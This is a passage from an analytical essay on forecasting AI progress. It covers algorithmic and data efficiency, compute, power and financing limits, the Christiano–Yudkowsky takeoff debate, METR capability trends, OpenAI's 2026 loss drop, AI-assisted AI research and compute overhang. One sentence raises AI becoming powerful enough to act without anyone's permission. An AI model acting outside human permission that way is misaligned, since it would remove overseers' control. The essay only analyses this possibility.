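How much this distorts current estimates depends on how often companies measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up figures to show why. In one example, a mixture of experts improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP but by 4 times at 10^25. In another, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the company will report a gain of about 3.3 times. But part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. The company can remove that part by using the 2026 algorithms to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

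The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is modest, but over a decade of scaling the gap could be a factor of hundreds. Davidson guesses that companies compare algorithms every few months, and so concludes that scale dependence only slightly slows an AI system improving its successors without more hardware. That is plausible, but the numbers are invented, and Davidson asks companies to publish the real ones.

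### How much comes from better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training text. Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues this about gains since the transformer became standard, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague, tests it directly. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained many combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold, while switching recipes between the same years improved it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection was drawn from the whole web, using a trained classifier to select text that makes models better.

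These training runs are tiny, about a 30,000th of the size of GPT-3's, and small models have less capacity, so they must learn more selectively. Dwarkesh also notes that many model improvements make it possible to use more compute rather than save it, for instance by stopping a run on many thousands of chips from breaking down. An experiment at this scale captures almost none of their benefit. The measured total, 1.57 times a year, is far below the estimates for leading models, as one would expect if many gains appear only in large runs.

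### Whether compute or ideas drive progress

These findings give some support to the view that compute drives progress. The transformer would have been only a modest improvement if compute budgets had stayed at their 2012 level, so part of the credit that the 2024 estimate gave to algorithms belongs to the growth of compute. Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas are good. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that some ideas that look bad in small experiments would work well at scale.

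But the compute would have been far less useful without the transformer. If the estimate of 352 is roughly right, a company that had kept scaling LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times its 2023 budget to keep up. Gains from compute and algorithms multiply each other, so it makes little sense to ask which one produced the progress.

Recent progress also suggests that compute is not the only input that matters. Epoch AI (2025) found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It observes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute hardly grew, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. According to a summary by Globaia, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. So new ideas and better data can sustain progress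 for a year or two. If compute stopped growing for long, new ideas would probably come more slowly too, because the largest gains of the past decade became clear only in larger and larger training runs.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which the group updated in November, gives these growth rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 times | since 2020 |
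| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | recent trend |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | since 2023 |

Multiplying the figures for cost and performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, which roughly accounts for the first row. Most of the growth in training compute therefore comes from higher spending, and only a small part from the cheaper computation Sutton had in mind.

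Chip sales are the weak point in the growth of training compute. The total computing power of chips sold grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but now grows only about two and a half times a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A training run that grows fivefold a year doubles its share of this supply every year, which can't continue for long.

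Companies have increased training compute partly by training for longer. According to Epoch AI, training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. But runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, companies will reach that limit around 2027. All else equal, annual growth in training compute would then fall from a factor of 5 to about 3.6.

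The leading companies have also increased their share of the world's chips, and that share can still grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other workloads. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent and their share grows by a third each year, they will have 40 per cent in about two and a half years and roughly 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can't grow faster than the world's supply.

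### Data centres and power

The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. It draws nearly a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes. All AI computing together uses tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to New York state's power demand.

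Training on the whole of Colossus 2 for nine months would use about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, assuming each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and a training run gets 40 per cent of that. This is nearly 30 times the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run with a published estimate. Hardware for much bigger runs therefore already exists, although companies need most of their chips for research and serving customers.

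The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but it seems likely to fall behind that pace. No site on Epoch AI's mid-2026 list of planned sites overtakes Colossus 2 until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then take the lead in January 2028 with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, compared with about 6 million if the old pace had continued. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so companies have already largely settled what they can switch on before 2028. However, they can spread a training run over several sites, so the single-site record limits the size of training runs less than it might seem.

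Electricity partly explains the wait. A suitable site needs a large grid connection, permits, equipment and a builder. Anthropic is using five sites from several developers at once to avoid waiting for any one of them.

### Running out of text

In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that public human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on it. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C FLOP needs √(C/0.3) tokens. Grok 4's compute budget would require about 41 trillion tokens, a nine-month run on Colossus 2 about 220 trillion, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP more than 800 trillion.

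Actual demand is higher because companies usually train on far more text than the rule suggests. Dwarkesh puts the excess at up to 100 times. If that means 2,000 tokens per parameter, even a model with Grok 4's training compute would require about 400 trillion tokens. A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* thinks the supply of text is plausibly already a problem at 2026 levels of compute and will be a serious one by 2028 to 2030.

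Companies make up the difference with synthetic data, which models generate. The clearest evidence that it saves compute comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. But somebody had to train the teacher first, so distillation reproduces existing abilities with less compute without showing how to go beyond them. Synthetic data can add something new when a program checks it, as with AlphaProof's proofs. Ordinary prose has no such check, and Dwarkesh leaves open whether synthetic data can enlarge the stock of text without making models worse.

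Pretraining doesn't seem to have stalled yet. If OpenAI's pretraining loss did fall faster in 2026, the company probably had not run out of useful data. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks and ways to check results more than it needs text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a deliberate search for data limits that would stop rapid progress, and concludes that they would probably only slow it. That seems the most reasonable view for now, but only the AI companies have the evidence that would settle the question.

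### Whether revenue can pay for the next steps

Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Wall Street's forecast for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Most of the spending comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, whose capital spending has been growing at about 70 per cent a year while the cash from their businesses grows at about 23 per cent. If those rates continued, their capital spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after such investment, had already dropped from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

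These companies can borrow or sell shares, and they are doing so. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash* mentions an $85 billion share sale by Alphabet. But investors who finance a shortfall want the spending to produce revenue eventually.

You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The two companies' revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. The total is slightly inflated because Anthropic counts sales through cloud providers in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may have slowed during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

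Much of this money goes back into computing. Anthropic's computing cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is about $40 billion a year, when its annualized revenue was about $65 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that a company has to buy capacity before it knows how many customers it will have, and that every new customer adds to the bill. In April, Anthropic had bought too little, and paying users ran into limits and outages.

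Lenders have been willing to cover the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Of that debt, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees most of the $34.5 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the guaranteed part and lent the other $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid after the rest, at 8.5 per cent. However, the financing depends on guarantees from suppliers that profit from the AI boom, and these would come due just when the boom was failing.

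The Information reports that a panel of executives at companies that rent out AI chips took the opposing view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would take around $7 trillion of investment.

### What earlier investment booms suggest

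Canals, railways and the internet all attracted more investment than they could use at the time. *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (Li, 2026), a note by an economist at the US Federal Reserve, explains how this can happen without anyone being foolish. In its model, a new technology will raise productivity by an amount that investors can learn only by investing. While there is less capital than the technology can absorb, each extra dollar earns an unusually high return. If the return stays high after a round of investment, investors conclude that the technology is bigger than they knew and invest again.

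Each round of investment is larger than the last if investors believe that doubling the known size of the technology more than halves the risk that its limit is just ahead. Investment then accelerates until it overshoots, and investors find out only when returns drop. During the IT boom, for example, companies laid large amounts of optical fibre that then sat unused.

American investment in equipment and intellectual property peaked at 11.5 per cent of GDP in 2000 and was only slightly lower by early 2026. Li, who is not speaking for the Fed, thinks AI might lead to significant overinvestment but doesn't conclude that anyone should curb it in advance. In the model, strong returns on the last round of spending look the same whether the limit is far away or one round ahead, so the revenue figures of 2026 give the scaling argument less support for 2029 than their size suggests.

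### Epoch's 2024 projection so far

In August 2024, Epoch AI projected that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times its estimate of the compute used for GPT-4. It identified power and chip production as the tightest limits and assumed that training compute would grow about fourfold a year. At that rate, a run in July 2025 would have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reached a similar conclusion in September 2025, but listed investor sentiment, regulation, chips and energy among the factors that could break the trend.

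From Grok 4, another 400-fold increase is needed. The date depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Growth in training compute per year | When a run reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5 times | spring 2029 |
| 4 times | late 2029 |
| 2.5 times (the recent growth of chip sales) | early 2032 |

A nine-month run of that size would need about 21 million H100s under the assumptions used above for Colossus 2. That is roughly all the AI computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025. A run that large is conceivable for 2030, but outsiders can't tell whether the largest runs have kept to the trend since Grok 4, because the leading developers no longer disclose enough to estimate their compute.

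### Which limit comes first

Chips and powered data centres currently seem to limit the growth of compute more than money does. AI chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI still described demand as outstripping supply in November. If money were the tighter constraint, chips would be going unsold and rental prices would be falling. I'm fairly confident this will remain true until the end of 2027, because the sites that will open by then are already under construction and the lenders have mostly committed.

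After that, money is the most likely limit. Once the leading companies have taken most of the world's AI chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if total spending more than doubles every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 per cent of today's world output. Analysts' forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* show the largest companies' spending levelling off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The judgement that money will be the limit in this later period is much less firm. Analysts have underestimated AI spending before, by some $245 billion within 2026 alone, and AI that replaced a large share of human labour could generate enough money to fund almost any level of spending.

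A slowdown in spending wouldn't stop progress. With flat budgets, companies would still add to their stock of chips every year, and each year's chips would be better. If physical compute grew by 2.5 times a year instead of 5, and algorithms kept improving threefold, effective compute would grow by 7.5 times a year instead of 15. Measured logarithmically, growth would be only about a quarter slower. The slowdown would be greater if algorithmic gains depend on scale as much as Gundlach and colleagues believe, because the threefold improvement would shrink too.

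## What "smooth progress" means and whether it holds

If effective compute grows more slowly, loss will also fall more slowly over time, even though every new model still lies on the same scaling curve. The slowdown will appear as a bend in a plot of loss against date, but not in a plot of loss against compute. People could disagree about whether this progress is smooth because the word covers at least four different properties.

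### Four properties

Progress is continuous if capability passes through every intermediate level. It is slow if this takes years rather than days. It is predictable if someone could have worked out in advance what the next model could do. It is regular if it follows a steady line when plotted against compute or time.

A process can have some of these properties without the others. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes grows into a colony of a million in under seven hours, which is continuous and predictable but very fast. A share price mostly moves in small steps that nobody can forecast. A continuous takeoff could also leave nobody time to react, for example if every level of ability between today's models and superintelligence lasted for one afternoon.

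The two kinds of regularity are the easiest to confuse. If loss L follows the power law L = k × C^(−α) and compute C grows by a factor of g each year, log L falls by α × log g a year. Going from tenfold to hundredfold growth doubles log g, so log L falls twice as fast. The table shows two invented companies with α = 0.05. Both increase their effective compute tenfold a year at first, but the second switches to a hundredfold after year 2.

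| Year | First company's compute | Its loss | Second company's compute | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.78 | 10 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.59 | 100 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.42 | 10,000 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.26 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |

Both companies reach a loss of 1.26 with 10,000 times their original compute, so the same scaling law holds exactly for both. But the second company reaches that loss a year earlier, and a forecast that extended its first three points by date would have been badly wrong.

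Scaling laws therefore support only the claim that loss falls regularly as compute increases. For progress to be regular over time, budgets must also grow, and chips and algorithms improve, at a steady rate. Predicting abilities requires knowing at what loss each one appears, and some appear only once loss falls below a threshold that nobody knew beforehand.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

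The best-known argument about continuity is between Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defined "slow takeoff" as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now.

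Christiano expects smooth progress mainly because he thinks somebody will build a worse version of any powerful AI first. Before anyone has an AI that can run a research laboratory well, several companies will have AIs that can do it badly or at great expense, and even those will be worth a lot of money. If a huge gain were available for a modest investment, a competitor would probably have taken it already. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, and expects an AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before one that is excellent at it. On his view AI disrupts the world sooner, because the weaker systems matter too, so he didn't mean the argument to be reassuring.

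People who expect a jump often point to human evolution. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same plan, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a gradual increase in some input can produce an enormous change in what a mind can do. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for developing technology, so their poor record is weak evidence of what a brain of that size could have done. AI companies try to make every model useful, so they are less likely than evolution was to leave so much ability unused.

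Yudkowsky also uses the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite. The important number was k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. While k was below 1, each chain of fissions died out after an average of 1/(1 − k) of them, which is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. When k reached 1.0006 the reaction sustained itself, and its power doubled about every two minutes. The team had raised k gradually the whole time. (They also knew in advance roughly where the threshold was, which is more than anyone can say about AI.)

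Yudkowsky also doesn't expect to see an advance warning in economic output, because regulation and slow-moving industries may keep weaker AI from adding much to GDP until AI is powerful enough to act without anyone's permission.

Events so far favour Yudkowsky on GDP. A mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, while the world economy is growing at about its usual rate. Shane Legg provisionally gives a 65 per cent chance that "Minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028. If it does, there is hardly time left for world output to double over four years first. Christiano's view fits the technology itself better, since each leading model has usually been a moderate improvement on an earlier one.

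Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on and chose one about mathematics. In early 2022, Christiano gave about an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is mild evidence for Yudkowsky, who gave the outcome about twice the probability. It is stronger evidence that neither of them could predict AI abilities well, since both had thought the outcome unlikely.

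They don't agree about the past either. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a discussion of their debate, one commenter estimated that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's perplexity within another year or two, and so didn't find the model very impressive. Another replied that GPT-3's impact had "nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank", the text dataset on which the estimate was based. They could both be right, because GPT-3 was a small jump in loss but also made learning from a few examples in the prompt practical for the first time.

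### Jumps in past technologies

The research group AI Impacts also measured jumps in years of ordinary progress, as the first commenter did, when it looked for discontinuities in the history of technology. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new invention raised it by 150 units at once, the invention would count as a discontinuity of about 150 years. In 2020, after examining dozens of trends, the group listed ten events that it was confident were jumps of more than a century, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

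The list includes the first nuclear weapons, for the energy they released per kilogram, and a ceramic superconductor from 1987 that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones. Other entries are easier to explain. The steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge broke size records because somebody paid for a much larger version of a familiar thing. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic was a jump partly because a cable that reaches only halfway is useless, just as a nearly right answer gets no credit under strict marking.

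These cases show that technology sometimes jumps, but we can't use them to estimate how often. AI Impacts searched for jumps, partly by asking people to suggest them, so its list contains far more of them than a random sample of trends would.

The jump in capabilities from reasoning models was tiny by this standard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that December. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for models without long reasoning, this gain would have taken about 25 months. It took six months, so o1 arrived roughly 19 months early. That matters a good deal to anyone planning around a particular date, but it is far less than a century of progress.

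### Trends in what models can do

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of how fast AI is improving. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then estimates the length of task, in human time, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR originally found that this length doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes an early 2026 update in which the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 was only about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year.

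Some of that break may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the AIs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improve steadily, their horizons will therefore seem to grow faster in that range. The best models passed through it between 2023 and early 2025, which could account for some of the speed-up in 2024. But it can't easily explain why the leading models of 2025, whose horizons were mostly past 30 minutes, kept improving as fast.

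A second check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined the human times, which METR treats as exact. It allowed for failed attempts, small samples and tasks that no person had finished. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

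So the trend is more trustworthy than any claim that a model can do, say, a 16-hour task, but it may become harder to follow. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed its rate of growth once, when reasoning models arrived, and has risen at a nearly constant rate since. Between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose from 155.1 to 162.5, a rate of 15 points a year, compared with 14 since September 2024. However, equal gains on the index don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability, because its scale comes from a statistical model of AI performance on various benchmarks.

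Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of the measures it examined, WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fit the results best. The benchmark is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies haven't aimed much reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, which may be why reasoning models didn't speed up progress there.

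The industry's record is also smoother than that of any single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) splits the index by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled, and it then led the industry for so long that its trend and the industry's were nearly the same. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

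METR's own figure for Anthropic is close to this. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably drove much of the acceleration but has no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist instead suspects that Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's earlier speed-up, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

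Anthropic's larger models may also explain the faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's index, on which the new trend is 29 points a year, and separates the company's biggest models from the rest. The data then fit quite well with a one-off jump when the Mythos family replaced Opus at the top, followed by a moderate speed-up to about 1.6 times the old slope. METR had argued against a jump on its own, without a speed-up.

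With so few models, each of these accounts can explain the same data points, but they lead to different forecasts. A larger model family would produce a single jump. Late adoption of reasoning training would change the slope once, after which the line would stay straight. If AI is speeding up its own development, the slope should keep increasing.

### The fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI provided a more direct test on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the loss of 13 base models on held-out company code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It then barely changed for almost three years, except in the unusually large GPT-4.5, before dropping to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration after February 2026, but that figure depends on how one draws the trend lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet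 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's full range as four to ten times.

Pachocki also linked levels of loss to abilities. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But he made that link after the models had already begun to solve them. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". That criticism is fair, and it also applies to the next drop in loss. OpenAI could probably forecast a planned model's loss quite closely without knowing what the model will be able to do.

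The relationship between loss and compute could still be entirely regular. OpenAI published no compute figures, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the loss follows a pure power law with the exponent of 0.050 that OpenAI measured in 2020 on web text. Starting from 0.90, a fall of 0.022 in a year would take about 1.6 times as much effective compute, and a fall of 0.156 would take about 45 times as much. The first is a near-stall, and the second is fast but believable for a company that is catching up. If the exponent for this code is only half as large, the two multiples are squared, to 2.7 and about 2,000. No company can expand its compute 2,000-fold in a year, so most of the larger gain would have to come from better methods.

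In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI was catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, in around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company fixed its problems, applied its accumulated improvements together, and then used the hardware it had built up for one or more larger runs. The timing fits this account, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, and about five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2.

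The long-run average supports gw. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.149 in about three years and eight months, or 0.041 a year. This is almost twice the fitted rate before 2026 and about a quarter of the rate since. A backlog also runs out, so if gw is right, the loss should soon go back to falling by about 0.04 a year and reach about 0.72 in late 2027. If the faster pace is permanent, the loss will be near 0.60 by then.

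The data may also exaggerate the bend. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures don't correct for it. Each token is harder to predict when the text is split into fewer, longer ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the new tokenizer split the code into 5 per cent fewer tokens. A model that predicted the whole text as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide real progress between the two models and make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were. But the switch can't explain the steep drop afterwards, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

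The test text is narrow as well as small, since it consists of one company's code. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from decisions such as how much code to include in the training data. A company that doubled the share of code would lower its loss on this test without making the model better at history or law. Pachocki's series would be far more convincing if it also tracked loss on ordinary prose.

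On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which METR then added to its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. If the whole field had discovered a much better way of pretraining in early 2026, both curves should have bent about equally. The difference between them fits a stall and recovery at OpenAI better.

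Yet neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index changed trend at the start of 2026. In a research note of 5 December, which METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports, three of its researchers suggested that a model's score depends on both how well it predicts the next token and how well it uses a long series of tokens to reason. By their account, OpenAI's models improved at reasoning from 2024 to 2025 while their next-token prediction stayed the same, and in 2026 better prediction began to contribute again.

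This is plausible, but for the index to stay straight, the gains from reasoning must have shrunk at about the time the gains from pretraining grew, and by about the same amount. That may be a coincidence, or it may be because a company has a roughly fixed budget of compute and researchers at any given time, so putting more into one stage of training leaves less for the other. If so, the index rises steadily because total investment does.

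### AI that does AI research

All these trends come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI takes over that work, better models will produce better methods, which will produce better models, so the rate of progress will depend on how much has already been made. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, then take about four and a half years instead of ten, and the tenth takes less than two months. If each doubling instead takes 20 per cent longer than the last because ideas get harder to find, progress slows. As in Fermi's reactor, a small difference around the threshold between slowing down and speeding up has a large effect, even if the curve has no sudden jumps.

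Compute might hold such a process back. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and a million tireless AI researchers would still share the same chips. One way to estimate the limit is a formula that economists use for production with two inputs:

speed of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, and both are 1 today. The number ρ describes how well one can substitute for the other. If ρ is negative, each is a bottleneck, and with K fixed at 1, the speed cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) however much labour there is. Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, with around −0.4 for American manufacturing.

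| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 100 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 102 |

With the manufacturing figure, even unlimited AI labour would make research less than six times as fast, but there is little reason to think that AI research resembles manufacturing. Since AlexNet, the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold, and the labour perhaps a few thousandfold. If compute and labour were as poor substitutes as that figure implies, labour should by now be the only thing in short supply and extra chips should be nearly worthless, but companies urgently want more of both.

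Defenders of the bottleneck reply that we should count how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model, rather than its raw compute, because many ideas can be shown to work only in large runs. That number has hardly changed, since total compute and the size of the best models have grown together. This reply repairs the argument but creates a new problem. A company with OpenAI's chips and a staff who thought ten times more slowly would surely make much slower progress. If faster thinking helps that much up to human speed, it would be odd for the benefit to stop exactly there.

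A compute bottleneck therefore probably limits the speedup, though nobody knows whether the limit is closer to 2x or 100x. Even the figure from manufacturing would mean more than five years of algorithmic progress in one year, which would still be continuous but hard to call slow.

Whether any of this has begun is disputed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. But according to The News International, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said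 in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

The two statements are compatible if AI now does much of the work but the work has also become harder, so the company needs AI's help just to keep progressing at its old rate. Something may also have changed in the weeks between them. But the October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was promoting several new models.

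In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether AI was making Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast. He thought other explanations were more plausible but couldn't rule it out. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects the change soon, and that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. So far, the indices for OpenAI and Anthropic have each steepened once and then stayed roughly straight, whereas a feedback loop would keep steepening them.

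## Compute overhang: how unused computing power could cause a jump

AI could also jump ahead without a feedback loop if a lot of computing power were already available when somebody found out how to use it. Researchers call this unused power a compute overhang, or sometimes a hardware or computing overhang. The World Wide Web spread in much the same way. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that it went very quickly from an obscure technical standard to a household name because homes and offices already had computers, many of them with modems.

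### What the term covers

"Compute overhang" has no agreed definition. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a LessWrong post, reports several definitions collected from friends. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post rejects this definition as useless, because very little hardware might be enough with good enough methods. It instead defines overhang as the extent to which companies could quickly scale up the largest training runs. By that definition there is an overhang now, since the Colossus 2 data centre could handle a far larger run than any whose size has a published estimate.

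In the original sense, the overhang consists of existing chips. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AIs exists before anyone has the software. A great many such AIs would then probably appear soon after the first. If the software instead came while the hardware was still expensive, powerful AIs would stay rare for a while.

Unspent money can also create an overhang, when companies could afford much larger training runs than they have tried. This kind takes longer to use up, because the chips and data centres needed may not exist yet.

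LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses the term for cases where new algorithms get far more out of existing computers. These algorithms may not have been discovered yet, like the much more efficient way of learning that Toby Ord thinks must exist. Or a company may know of improvements that it hasn't yet combined in a large model. If gw is right, OpenAI had built up a backlog of such improvements before its pretraining loss dropped in 2026.

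### From one model to a million copies

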